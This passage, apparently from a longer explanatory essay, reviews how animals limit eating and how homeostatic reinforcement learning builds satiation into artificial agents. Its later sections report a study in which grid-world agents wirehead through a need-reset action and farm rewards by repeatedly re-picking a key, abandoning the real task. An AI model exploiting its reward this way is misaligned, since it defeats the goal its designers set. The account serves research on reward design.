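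In the STEP 1 trial, which John Wilding and colleagues published in 2021, 1,961 adults with obesity or overweight received weekly injections of semaglutide or a placebo for 68 weeks. Both groups also received advice on diet and exercise. Those on semaglutide lost an average of 14.9% of their weight, compared with 2.4% for those on the placebo. Tirzepatide, a drug that also activates the receptor for another gut hormone, GIP, produced greater weight loss. In the SURMOUNT-1 trial of 2022, people on the highest dose lost an average of 20.9% in 72 weeks, compared with 3.1% on placebo. Both drugs had much larger effects than leptin had in people with ordinary obesity.

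The weight loss depends on continued treatment. Wilding's group followed 327 of the STEP 1 participants for a year after the injections and lifestyle advice ended. Those who had taken semaglutide had lost 17.3% of their weight on average, and they regained about two thirds of that. Weight loss also levels off during treatment, probably because falling fat reserves increase hunger until it offsets the drug's effect. The drugs strongly suppress eating, but they don't seem to change the weight that the rest of the system defends.

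Weekly injections of a GLP-1 drug don't cleanly test the natural signal, because gut GLP-1 rises after a meal and soon disappears, whereas the drug stays in the blood day and night. Jiang and colleagues note that drugs in the blood can't reach most of the brain's GLP-1 receptors. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which silencing the stomach nerve fibres that carry GLP-1 receptors weakened the effect of CCK on eating but not the effect of a GLP-1 drug, so the drug must work by another route.

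GIP is even more confusing, because drugs that activate its receptor and drugs that block it both cause weight loss. *Opposing GIPR brainstem circuits differentially control feeding behaviour* (Figueredo Burgos, Lopez-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Neurons with GIP receptors in one part of the brainstem weaken satiation, and those in a neighbouring part reduce eating.

### Full, but only of food

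People who are too full to eat more dinner can often still eat dessert, partly because of sensory-specific satiety. Repeated exposure to one taste reduces the appetite for that taste, whatever is happening in the gut, so a new taste can restart a meal.

Minère, Wilhelms and colleagues (2025), in *Thalamic opioids from POMC satiety neurons switch on sugar appetite*, found that the POMC neurons that reduce eating also increase the appetite for sugar. When a full mouse eats sugar, these neurons release beta-endorphin, one of the body's own opioids, along with the substances that cause satiety. The opioid inhibits cells in the thalamus, a relay area deep in the brain, and the mouse keeps eating. According to Max Planck Neuroscience's *Dessert stomach emerges in the brain*, ordinary or fatty food did not activate this pathway. Blocking it stopped full mice from eating extra sugar but had no effect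 on hungry ones. The response appeared even in mice that had never tasted sugar. Brain scans of volunteers who received sugar solution through a tube showed a response in the same area.

Henning Fenselau, who led the study, suggests that this helped animals take advantage of sugar, which is rare in nature and provides quick energy. The idea is plausible, but the study did not test it. The experiments showed that the same cells can restrain one kind of intake and promote another.

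Satiation for food may only slightly reduce other kinds of acquisition. When AgRP neurons are active, mice pay less attention to thirst, danger and other mice. Eating removes this effect, so a full animal is freer to pursue other things. The evidence from people is mixed. Alison Jing Xu, Norbert Schwarz and Robert Wyer reported in 2015 that hungry people took more free binder clips than people who had just eaten, though they liked the clips no better. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Jacob Orquin and Robert Kurzban found that low blood sugar made people more willing to pay and work for food but less willing to do so for other things.

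GLP-1 drugs may also reduce some appetites other than hunger. In a trial that Christian Hendershot and colleagues published in 2025, 48 adults with alcohol use disorder received low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. Those on semaglutide craved alcohol less and drank less on drinking days, but they drank on as many days as those on the placebo. The trial was small, and alcohol, which people consume, is much closer to food than money or territory is.

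Satiation does not always end even the gathering of food, as the red squirrels' autumn hoarding shows.

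## What animals do when foraging becomes cheap and safe

Most pets, farm animals and laboratory animals get their food without searching for it or being hunted while they eat. The three accounts of restraint predict different behavior in these conditions. If the energy and time spent on foraging limit how much an animal takes, a time minimizer should meet its need sooner and turn to something else, while an energy maximizer should take all it can. If danger is the limit, animals should grow fatter once it is gone. If the signals that end a meal are enough by themselves, easy access to food should make little difference.

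### A rule for rare gluts

*Costs of Foraging Predispose Animals to Obesity-Related Mortality* (McNamara, Houston and Higginson, 2015) models how an animal should respond to a glut, when food is abundant and the animal can gather it with little effort or danger. Wild gluts are usually short, as when a tree fruits. The animal in the model faces the starvation–predation trade-off and can also die of illness from carrying too much fat, a risk that rises faster and faster with weight. It is safe from predators while it rests.

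In normal times the animal forages just enough to keep its fat steady. Let A(x) be its death rate from all three causes when it keeps x units of fat, and let N be the amount of fat that makes this rate lowest. In a glut it can quickly and safely put on as much fat as it likes. Afterwards it can rest and live off the surplus until its fat falls back to N, when it has to forage again. Let R(x) be its death rate while it rests with x units of fat.

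An extra gram of fat gives the animal a little more time at rest. During that time it dies at the rate R for its fattest state. Without the extra gram, it would have spent the same time foraging as usual and dying at the rate A(N). The gram is worth adding as long as the resting rate is the lower of the two, so the best amount of fat to reach in a glut, G, is the amount at which they are equal:

R(G) = A(N).

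In McNamara and colleagues' example, the normal reserve, N, is about 0.20 units of fat, and the level the animal fattens to, G, is about 0.50. The animal should therefore fatten to two and a half times its normal reserve and then live off the fat.

If the glut never ends and the animal still follows the rule its ancestors evolved, it stays at G. By the equation, it then dies at the same rate as its ancestors did in the wild, despite its safety from predators. Predators caused about 60% of its ancestors' deaths, while illness from excess fat causes about 86% of deaths at G. The animal could cut its death rate by more than half by keeping its fat at about 0.24.

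Past danger makes the problem worse. The model predicts that animals whose ancestors faced more danger should be leaner in normal times, because carrying fat on foraging trips is riskier, but should fatten more when food is abundant, because time at rest is more valuable.

| Danger the ancestors faced | Fat in normal times | Fat in a glut | Deaths per thousand animals per unit of time, if the glut never ends |
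|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| As in the example | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| Twice as great | 0.17 | 0.60 | 2.31 |

An animal whose ancestors had no predators gains nothing from resting, so it doesn't overeat when food is abundant. (In the 2016 threshold model, a safe animal stored far more fat, but fat didn't harm health in that model.) A population that looks restrained in the wild because foraging is dangerous should therefore overeat most when food becomes plentiful and safe.

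The model also predicts that if fat did half as much harm, the animal would fatten to about 0.63 units in a glut, and the death rate from fat would hardly change. McNamara and colleagues use this to explain why fat is still so harmful. High fat levels were rare and brief in the wild, so selection had little opportunity to make fat safer.

Taken literally, the equation fails for people. Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated in 2007 that about 1% of hunter-gatherers died each year in early adulthood. In rich countries today, the rate from all causes is closer to 0.1–0.2%, so obesity can't be killing young adults at the hunter-gatherer rate. The model also treats obesity as an immediate risk, whereas its harm builds up over decades, and McNamara and colleagues say that accounting for this would need a new model. They also ask how selection could have set a target weight that hunter-gatherers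 almost never reach. They answer that the model illustrates an idea and need not match the details. Foraging might have had another drawback, such as taking time from courtship, and the same reasoning would apply.

The idea does explain why overweight animals level off at a high weight and resist losing it, a pattern that a simple insurance account leaves out. Animals following a rule with a target should do both.

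### Unlimited food in kennels and laboratories

Surveys in developed countries have found that between 34% and 59% of dogs are obese, according to Raffan, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *A Deletion in the Canine POMC Gene Is Associated with Weight*. Owners decide how much most dogs eat, so these figures partly reflect owners' feeding habits. Dittmann, Lakatos and colleagues (2024) tested dogs' appetite more directly in *Low resting metabolic rate and increased hunger*. They fasted 28 pet Labradors for 14 hours, then offered them canned food every 20 minutes until each dog left some or brought it back up. The dogs ate 1.9 kg on average, which contained about twice the energy they needed for the day. Ten stopped only when they vomited or regurgitated. A single meal after a fast shows how late a dog's satiety signals can take effect, but not how much the dog would eat day after day.

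Eating less prolongs dogs' lives. Richard Kealy and colleagues followed 24 pairs of Labrador littermates and gave one dog in each pair a quarter less food than the other. In 2002 they reported that the dogs on the smaller ration lived a median of 13 years, compared with 11.2 for their siblings.

In a long study of rhesus monkeys at the University of Wisconsin, Ricki Colman and colleagues let one group eat freely and gave another about 30% less. By 2009, half of the free-fed monkeys were still alive, compared with 80% of the others. In another long study, at the US National Institute on Aging, Julie Mattison and colleagues found no such difference in survival in 2012, but their comparison group received measured portions, which kept the monkeys from getting fat. The Wisconsin diet also contained far more sugar, so free access may not fully explain the lower survival there.

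The type of food affects how much rats eat, too. In 1976 Anthony Sclafani and Deleri Springer offered one group of adult rats cookies, cheese and other supermarket foods along with their usual chow, and another group only chow. Both groups had unlimited food, but the rats offered supermarket foods gained much more weight. The signals that end a meal limited the rats' eating fairly well on one dull food but poorly on a varied, rich diet, as one would expect from sensory-specific satiety.

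### Chickens that no longer stop

Breeders can unintentionally weaken an animal's restraint in a few decades. University flocks in Alberta and Arkansas preserve the meat chickens of 1957, 1978, 1995 and 2015 by breeding them without further selection. Carney, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Evolution of maternal feed restriction practices over 60 years of selection*, raised hens from all four. They let some eat freely and rationed the others to keep them at the weight that breeding companies now recommend for the mothers of meat chickens.

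| Strain | Weight at about six weeks on unlimited food | Feed that kept hens on the target weight, as a share of what free-fed hens ate |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 449 g | 99.4% |
| 1978 | 865 g | 57% |
| 1995 | 1,566 g | 29.5% |
| 2015 | 1,953 g | 24.9% |

The 1957 hens could eat as much as they wanted and still stayed at about the weight that farmers now have to maintain in their descendants by rationing feed.

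Farmers limit how much the parents of meat chickens eat. *Food restriction reduces neurogenesis in the avian hippocampal formation* puts the usual ration at 33–40% of what the birds would eat, and links unrestricted feeding to lameness, heart failure, lower fertility and more deaths, among other problems. Meat birds rarely live long enough for these problems to matter much. *The effect of feed and water provision strategies* gives their lifespan as six to eight weeks, and their parents' as 60 to 70 weeks. Rationing keeps the parents healthier but leaves them hungry. Carney and colleagues cite studies in which rationed hens pace, peck repeatedly at objects and drink far too much.

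A bird that grows faster needs more food, so a bigger appetite doesn't necessarily mean weaker satiation. The two modern strains also had more breast muscle and less abdominal fat than the older ones, so much of their food went into growth. Dunn, Meddle and colleagues (2013) provide better evidence about satiation in *Decreased expression of the satiety signal receptor CCKAR*. They crossed a meat strain with a lighter egg-laying strain and bred the descendants for 16 generations. The birds had two versions of a chromosome region near the gene for a receptor of the satiety hormone CCK. Body weight differed by up to 19% between birds with two copies of the fast-growth version and birds with two copies of the slow-growth one. Birds with the fast-growth version made roughly half as much of the receptor's messenger RNA in most of the tissues where the amount differed between versions.

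The researchers then injected three-week-old chickens with CCK and measured how much they ate in the next half hour. Slow-growth birds ate 81% less than they did after a dummy injection, while fast-growth birds ate about as much as before. In the brain region that controls appetite, fast-growth birds had about four times as much messenger RNA for AgRP, a protein that promotes eating, as slow-growth birds.

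The gene explains under 5% of the variation in weight, so it is one cause among many. Its fast-growth version is older than the modern meat industry. Traditional heavy breeds carry it, and Dunn and colleagues suspect that it came from fighting birds, which people bred for size and muscle. Selecting directly for weight can raise or lower appetite. *Hypothalamic Regulation of Food Intake in Obese and Anorexic Avian Models (2016)* describes two lines of chickens that breeders selected over more than 57 generations for high or low weight at 56 days old. All the birds in the heavy line become obese, and those in the light line are anorexic to varying degrees.

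### Cavefish and Labradors

Natural selection can also weaken the limits on appetite. The Mexican tetra, a small fish, has a sighted form in rivers and several blind forms in caves, where nothing photosynthesizes and food arrives irregularly with bats and floods. Aspiras, Rohner and colleagues (2015), in *Melanocortin 4 receptor mutations contribute to the adaptation of cavefish*, let fish from both habitats eat as many worms as they liked for a day. Fish descended from those in the Tinaja cave ate about 2.4 times as much as river fish, after adjustment for body size. River fish ate more after several weeks without food. The Tinaja fish did not, because they already ate as if starved when well fed.

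These fish carry mutations in MC4R, a melanocortin receptor through which AgRP and POMC neurons control appetite. To measure the effect of the mutations, Aspiras and colleagues bred fish from another cave, Pachón, where only some fish have them. Young fish with two mutated copies ate about 20% more than those with one, and they lost less weight during a three-week fast. Older fish showed no difference in appetite, so other genes must account for most of the Tinaja fish's hunger. Cave fish can also survive without overeating. Pachón fish ate no more than river fish but stored more fat, and they lost only about half as much weight in a two-month fast.

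The Tinaja fish had five times as much fat as river fish and greatly enlarged, fatty livers, yet in early observations they seemed as healthy and lived about as long. *The metabolome of Mexican cavefish shows a convergent signature* reports that cavefish also have high blood sugar and insulin resistance, which in people would be signs of diabetes. This fits McNamara and colleagues' argument about why fat stays harmful. Cavefish have to live with large reserves for long periods, so selection had more opportunity to reduce the damage, and their restraint in eating seems to have weakened along with the harm from overeating.

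Raffan and colleagues found that some Labradors lack 14 letters of DNA in the gene for POMC. A copy with this deletion can't produce beta-MSH, which acts on the melanocortin receptors, or the opioid beta-endorphin. Each copy with the deletion adds about 1.9 kg to a dog's weight, and owners report that these dogs are keener on food. This evidence doesn't quite support the common claim that Labradors have lost their sense of fullness.

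Dittmann and colleagues found that Labradors with one copy of the deletion were hungrier than unaffected dogs but became full at about the same point. Three hours after a normal meal, the researchers showed each dog a sausage and sealed it in a plastic box with holes in it. Dogs with the deletion spent longer pawing, biting and watching the box. When given unlimited food, however, they ate 336 kJ per kilogram of body weight, compared with 333 for the others. This meal was an imprecise test of fullness, since many of the unaffected dogs stopped only when they vomited, and it included no dogs with two copies. The researchers also measured energy use in flat-coated retrievers, a related breed in which the deletion is common. Those with two copies used about 25% less energy at rest than unaffected dogs. Affected dogs gain weight because they seek food more and need less of it.

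About 12% of POMC genes in British Labradors have the deletion, compared with 45% in a group of 81 Labradors kept for breeding assistance dogs. Raffan and colleagues suggest that trainers, who reward puppies with food, tend to pick the hungry ones. If so, people have been selecting for weak restraint because it makes dogs easier to teach.

### Stores outside the body

An animal that hides seeds in bark can store food without being slowed down by fat. Tits and chickadees are useful for studying the difference this makes because they are all small birds of 8 to 20 grams that face cold winters, but only some of them hoard. Great tits and blue tits store nothing. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) reports that a willow tit or Siberian tit may store 50,000 items or more in a year. Storing 50,000 in 100 autumn days would mean hiding 500 a day.

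Hoarding birds still keep their fat low. Ekman and Lilliendahl weighed willow tits on a perch fixed to an electronic balance. The dominant birds in each flock, which get first access to food, carried about half a gram less fat than their subordinates. When the researchers removed the dominant birds, the subordinates slimmed to the same level. More secure access to food made these birds leaner, whereas it makes Labradors fatter. The birds still had to escape hawks, so they had a reason to lose fat they no longer needed as a reserve.

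The willow tit is restrained about fat and almost unrestrained about seeds. Several things do limit the hoard.

Theft limits how much food an animal can store. Stephen Vander Wall and Stephen Jenkins estimated in 2003 that thieves take between 2% and 30% of rodents' scattered caches every day. An animal that hides 500 seeds a day and loses 2% of its store a day can never have more than 25,000, because it would then lose as many as it hides. At 10% the limit is 5,000. Birds try to reduce these losses. Mountain chickadees prefer to hide food out of sight of red-breasted nuthatches, which steal it, but don't seem to mind being watched by juncos, which don't steal it.

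Memory also limits hoarding. In an experiment that Brodin describes, marsh tits hid sunflower seeds with a plastic cup over one eye. When the experimenters moved the cup to the other eye, the birds found seeds no better than by searching at random, because what one eye sees goes to the opposite half of the brain. The species that hoard most have about twice as much hippocampus, a brain region involved in spatial memory, for their weight as non-hoarders do. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so remembering a larger hoard takes more energy for as long as the animal keeps it. Stored food can also rot. Thomas Waite and Dan Strickland found in 2006 that Canada jays in Ontario raised fewer young after warm autumns, and they suspected that the birds' stores had spoiled. Hoarding also helps an animal only if it stays near its stores. Willow tits defend one territory all winter, whereas great tits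 wander over a much larger area in loose flocks.

Hunger can increase hoarding. Rats eat more after a fast, but golden hamsters do not, as Silverman and Zucker showed in 1976. Timothy Bartness and colleagues found that Siberian hamsters carry more food home after a fast. Injecting their brains with AgRP, a signal that makes mice eat, also increased hoarding more than eating. Being well fed therefore limits hoarding to some degree in hamsters, though the willow tit's behaviour in autumn shows that satiation does not always limit storing.

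### Killing more than they eat

Some predators kill far more prey than they can use, which biologists call surplus killing. A fox in a henhouse is the familiar example. In 1972, Hans Kruuk described cases in the wild, including foxes that killed large numbers of nesting gulls on dark nights, and spotted hyenas that killed 82 Thomson's gazelles on one stormy night in the Serengeti and ate from only a few.

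Kruuk proposed that a full carnivore stops searching and hunting but still tends to catch and kill prey that is right in front of it. Normally this makes little difference, mainly because prey run away, but also because a full animal doesn't go looking for more. On a very dark night, though, the gulls and gazelles barely tried to escape, and hens in a henhouse can't escape.

Surplus killing may be less wasteful than it looks. A predator may return to a carcass, store it or feed it to its young, and a farmer who clears away dead hens the next morning can't know whether the fox would have come back. Eating only part of a kill can also be efficient. If each carcass is treated as a patch, the marginal value theorem implies that a predator should leave it sooner when the next is easy to get. Scott Gende and colleagues found in 2001 that bears ate less of each salmon when salmon were plentiful,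 and concentrated on the richest parts. This doesn't explain why the hyenas killed so many gazelles and ate nothing from most of them.

Kruuk's explanation has the widest consequences, because it confines the animal's restraint to searching, while catching is limited only by how difficult the prey are. Such an animal will look moderate wherever food has to be found and caught. The willow tit's moderation is partial in another way, since the risk from hawks limits the fat it carries but not the seeds it hides. Neither animal has a general disposition to take only enough. The best evidence that some restraint survives a change of setting comes from the 1957 hens, which stopped at a modest weight despite having unlimited feed and no predators. Their descendants kept that restraint only until breeders began selecting the fastest-growing birds.

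## Homeostatic reinforcement learning, an engineered form of satiation

The signals that end a meal make each further mouthful less attractive. A designer can build something similar into an artificial agent by rewarding it for bringing an internal level closer to a target. This is called homeostatic reinforcement learning, after homeostasis, the way a body keeps its internal conditions stable. Keramati and Gutkin proposed it as a theory of animal behaviour in *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (2011), and AI researchers later adopted it.

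The idea has an older source in psychology, Clark Hull's 1943 proposal that animals learn to repeat whatever reduces their bodily needs. Hull's theory dominated research on motivation in the 1940s and 1950s, but it did not easily explain why animals eat and drink before they run short, why people work for money, which relieves no bodily need, or why food that goes straight into a vein does little to reinforce behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, argue that reinforcement learning explains most of these observations, because an agent that learns to predict rewards can act before a need arises and can value things that lead to food.

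### Reward as the fall in drive

In this theory, the internal state is a list of levels, such as blood sugar, water and body temperature, each with its own set point. Drive is a single number that measures how far the whole list is from its set points. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it lowers the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after).

An outcome that raises the drive earns a negative reward.

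Suppose energy is the only need and drive is the square of the shortage or excess. An agent is 6 units short and eats 3 units at a time.

| Portion | Energy level afterwards | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 units short | 36 | 9 | 27 |
| Second | At the set point | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Third | 3 units over | 0 | 9 | −9 |

The agent does best by stopping after the second portion, even if the third takes no effort to get and no predator is near. If it earned 3 points for every portion instead, it would have a reason to keep eating until the food ran out.

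The value of a single meal rises with its size and then falls. For the same agent, a meal of 6 units is worth 36 points, one of 9 units is worth 27, and one of 12 units is worth nothing. Several earlier models multiplied the size of the meal by the animal's hunger, so a larger meal was always better. Keramati and Gutkin suggest testing the two ideas against each other by offering slightly hungry animals increasingly large portions.

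For several needs, they raise each deviation to a power n, add up the results and take the m-th root:

D = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m).

Here hᵢ is the level of one need and hᵢ* is its set point. Squared distance, where n = 2 and m = 1, treats every need separately, so thirst doesn't change the value of food. When n > m > 1, the needs compete. With n = 4 and m = 2, an agent that is 6 units short of energy and has no other need gets a reward of 27 for its first portion. If it is also 6 units short of water, the same portion gives a reward of only about 14. Animals' needs also seem to compete. Calcium deprivation reduces their appetite for phosphorus, and hunger reduces their interest in sex.

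This drive also makes the agent cautious. To the agent that is 6 units short, a guaranteed 3 units of food is worth 27 points, while an even chance of 6 units or nothing is worth 18 on average.

### Why seeking this reward keeps the body stable

Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its internal state as close as possible to the set points, provided that it discounts the future. Discounting means that each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. Let D₀ be the drive at the start and D₁, D₂ and so on the drive after each step. The discounted total is

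(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. The sum subtracts it at the end of one step and adds it back, with slightly less weight, at the start of the next. Collecting terms gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent cannot change D₀, so it can raise the total only by reducing the second bracket, which is the discounted sum of all its future deviations.

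Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term vanishes, so the total reward depends only on the first and last drives. An agent that is 6 units short and eats 6 units earns 36. An agent that starts equally short, starves until it is 12 units short and then eats 12 units earns −108 and then 144, which also adds up to 36. If γ is 0.9, the first agent still earns 36 but the second earns only 21.6.

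Keramati and Gutkin suggest that this is why animals discount future rewards. This suggestion is weaker than the proof, because animals already have another reason to prefer early rewards, which is that they may die before a delayed one arrives. The discount factor γ also determines how urgent a shortage is. At 0.99, a common setting in AI training, an agent loses only 0.36 points for each step it spends 6 units short.

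### Animal behaviour the theory reproduces

In a 1980 experiment, rats received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Their temperature fell sharply on the first day, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the rats received the cue without the alcohol, and their temperature rose above normal. They had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that could either warm up or do nothing when it received the cue. It learned to warm up, because this leaves a smaller total deviation from normal temperature than becoming very cold.

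They also modelled a 1969 experiment by McFarland, in which thirsty birds had learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water, into the mouth for one group and through a tube into the stomach for the other. The first group switched to the yellow key and pecked less as they became less thirsty. The second group never switched, although water satisfied the birds equally well by either route. The model reproduces both results if the reward depends on an estimate based on taste, while the internal level depends on the water the bird actually receives. The mouse neurons that respond to the first lick of food could supply such an estimate.

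Keramati and Gutkin use errors in estimation to explain overeating. They add a bonus for very tasty food that doesn't depend on need. With a bonus of 18 points a portion, the agent in the table gets rewards of 45, 27, 9 and −9 for its first four portions, so it eats three and ends 3 units over its set point. When drive is squared distance from the set point, the bonus has exactly the same effect as raising the set point by the bonus divided by twice the portion size. The same arithmetic applies if a designer combines a homeostatic reward with a fixed reward for each unit gathered, so the agent still stops, but later.

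Keramati and Gutkin also asked how an animal could learn to avoid fatal states without visiting them. Their simulated agent started 30 units from its set point and could move one unit either way at each step. In a million steps it never got more than 40 units away. Small moves away from the set point brought small punishments, so the agent turned back early. This method works only where the agent can reverse its mistakes.

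These simulations show that the theory can produce the behaviour, but they are weak tests, because the results were already known and the model has several adjustable parameters. A later study gave more direct support (cited in the review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025). It found that mice can learn to prefer a fluid for how well it rehydrates them, and traced a pathway that carries information about fluid balance to the brain's dopamine neurons, which are involved in learning from reward.

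The theory covers only needs that the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin leave out social rewards and novelty, and they accept that a parent may sacrifice its own stability for its young. The drive in their theory is also symmetrical, so being 3 units over counts as much as being 3 units short. This fits body fat poorly, because a shortfall is more dangerous than an excess. A designer could choose a lopsided drive, and the proof would still hold because it doesn't depend on the drive's shape.

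### Bodies that run down

In the original model, an agent's internal state doesn't change when it does nothing, so it could reach its set point once and rest for ever. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, gave the agent a body that uses up its stores whatever it does. They also replaced discrete time steps with continuous time and proved the equivalence again, using integration by parts. Their simulated agent lived in a two-dimensional space with four resources. It had to rest or sleep when too tired, and it started out knowing nothing about its body or surroundings. By the end of training, it rated places near a resource more highly when it was short of that resource.

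Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, ran a simpler version with two resources, whose set points were 1 and 2. Both levels settled near their set points, and the agent's behaviour levelled off by about 14,000 steps. While the agent was still exploring, its stores fell below zero, which would have killed an animal, but the simulation continued. Fatigue gives these agents only a mild form of what *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls vulnerability, in which an agent finds it harder to recover as its condition worsens.

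Other researchers have trained agents that control simulated bodies. In *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, Yoshida and colleagues (2021) compared several ways of calculating a homeostatic reward, and rewarding the fall in drive worked best. Bhargava and her co-authors report that Yoshida's group also found that agents rewarded simply for capturing food did not learn to keep their internal state stable. The 2025 review describes simulated agents that learned to move their whole bodies only because they had to reach food, and a real robot that ran on the same principle. It also describes work by Dulberg and colleagues, who gave each need its own learner and let the learners compete to choose the next action. In complex environments, this was more efficient than a single learner.

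When needs affect one another, the best policy may let one need worsen for a while to meet another. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin give the example of a fever, which moves body temperature away from its set point and helps end an infection.

A set point also doesn't limit how much an agent gathers before a shortage. *Planning and hierarchical behaviors in homeostatic optimal control* (2025) combined homeostatic errors with a penalty for movement, and its agents planned ahead by stocking up when resources were sparse. A surplus can reduce the total deviation from the set point. For example, if an agent loses 1 unit of energy a step and expects six steps without food, its squared deviations add up to 91 if it starts at its set point and 28 if it starts 3 units above. A longer gap would justify a larger surplus. Food that an agent stores outside its body, as willow tits do, doesn't count towards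 the excess, so this reward by itself would put no limit on a hoard.

Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin also discuss a proposal that people treat financial goals as set points and accumulate wealth by reaching one goal after another. If reaching each goal leads to a higher one, the person is satiated at every stage but keeps accumulating. The review describes a model of cocaine addiction with a related feature, a need that depends on past use as well as the present state. Drug use escalates in that model.

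### Why total reward has a ceiling

The rewards in the portion table add up to 27 + 9 − 9 = 27. This is the starting drive of 36 minus the final drive of 9. The drives in between cancel out, because each step begins where the last one ended. Over any number of steps,

total reward = D₀ − D(final),

which cannot be more than D₀, because drive is never below zero. Mathematicians call a sum that collapses in this way a telescoping sum.

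An agent can't get around this ceiling by making itself hungry again. If it drops 3 units below its set point and then eats them back, it loses 9 points and then regains 9. Discounting doesn't help either, because the discounted total is D₀ minus a quantity that is never negative. The simulated running robot, by contrast, can keep earning reward for as long as it runs.

The ceiling exists only because the agent loses points when its needs grow. If the designer rewarded relief but did not penalize growing need, an agent that became 6 units hungry every day and ate its fill would earn 36 points a day indefinitely, and more if it found a way to get hungry faster.

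Some AI safety researchers favour bounded rewards because an agent whose total reward is limited has little to gain from extreme actions. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested whether such a limit also stops an agent from exploiting its reward.

### Agents that could reset their own needs

Metoyer used a small grid world in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Solving it earned between 0.1 and 1 point, with faster solutions earning more. The agent also had three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening or closing doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. The drive was the sum of their squares, so it started at 0.75, and the agent received any fall in drive as extra reward.

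One of the agent's seven actions set all three needs to zero in some runs and did nothing in the others. An agent that used it at the start of an episode earned the whole 0.75 at once. Interfering with one's own reward signal in this way is called wireheading. Metoyer trained the agents with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and counted a run as solved if the agent succeeded in at least 90% of episodes near the end of training.

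There were 20 runs for each combination of two growth rates and two versions of the algorithm, one with normalization and one without. Normalization is a routine step that rescales the learning signal within each batch of experience.

| Growth of each need per step | Normalization | Solved without the reset | Solved with the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
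| 1/40 | On | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Agents with the reset solved the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. They solved a second task, which required unlocking a door and picking up a ball, in none of 20 runs, compared with all 20 without the reset.

The trained agents would have earned more by solving the task than by abandoning it. Because of the ceiling, an agent that never solves the task can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer worked out solutions for 200 layouts of the first task, and in every layout an agent that used the reset once or twice and then went to the goal earned at least 1.46. The trained agents earned about 0.7.

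The agents did not press the reset compulsively. They used it in 6% to 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, less than the 14% expected from random choice, and in 19% to 27% when needs grew quickly. Their choices stayed close to random overall. They picked up the key in most episodes but opened the door in only about one in six.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent that acts at random uses the reset about 91 times in a full episode. The first use typically comes within a few steps and earns most of the 0.75. By the next use, if needs grow at the slower rate, each has risen to only about 0.04, so the reset earns less than a hundredth of a point. The agent is already close to the most it can earn from relief, and it reaches the goal too rarely for the goal reward to stand out.

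The reset also removed useful guidance. Without it, the needs rewarded the agent for picking up the key and opening the door, which are steps towards the goal. With normalization on and needs that grew slowly, agents given these rewards solved the first task in all 20 runs, compared with 11 of 20 for agents with only the task reward. With the reset added, they solved it in only 1 of 20. Most of the benefit came from rewarding these steps, since agents whose needs never grew back learned about as quickly.

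The normal mice that starved when Coleman joined them to *db/db* mice are a rough biological parallel, except that the mice had no control over the signal that stopped them eating, while Metoyer's agents produced their own.

### Charging for the reset

Metoyer then charged agents each time they used the reset, in the setting with slow growth and normalization on.

| Charge per use | Runs solved | Steps spent on the reset (median) |
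|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |

A penalty of 0.1 is much less than the 0.75 reward for the first reset, but it applies to every reset. An agent that made 91 random resets would lose about 9 points, twelve times the most it could gain from relieving its needs. With a penalty of 0.01, it would lose about 0.9, only slightly more than that maximum gain. An agent that solves the task gains very little from resetting, because solving the task also relieves its needs. In a simplified version of the task, the best policy stopped using the reset once the penalty exceeded about 0.011.

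The recovery was incomplete, as agents with the 0.1 penalty learned more slowly than agents that had no reset. Metoyer had also expected this penalty to fail, with about 3 of 20 runs solved, and tested nothing between 0.01 and 0.1. Still, a modest cost penalty here curbed an action that the designer had identified in advance.

### Repeating a rewarded action

An agent can also exploit its reward by repeating an action that relieves a need, which Metoyer calls farming. In the first task, some agents without the reset kept dropping the key and picking it up again. With normalization on, this became more common as needs grew faster, rising from none of 20 runs when needs grew by 1/160 a step to 4 at 1/60, 9 at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. With normalization off, it never happened.

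Farming was not worthwhile either, because it kept one need low while the other two rose almost to their maximum. At the fastest growth rate, 1/20 a step, the farmers lost about 1.3 to 1.5 points an episode to their needs.

In the second task, agents also went through a phase of repeated pick-ups. At the fastest growth rate, the typical run peaked at about 28 pick-ups per episode. Metoyer had predicted lasting farming in this task too, but the behavior faded in almost every run, and the agents solved the task every time.

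### Faults in the reward and faults in the learner

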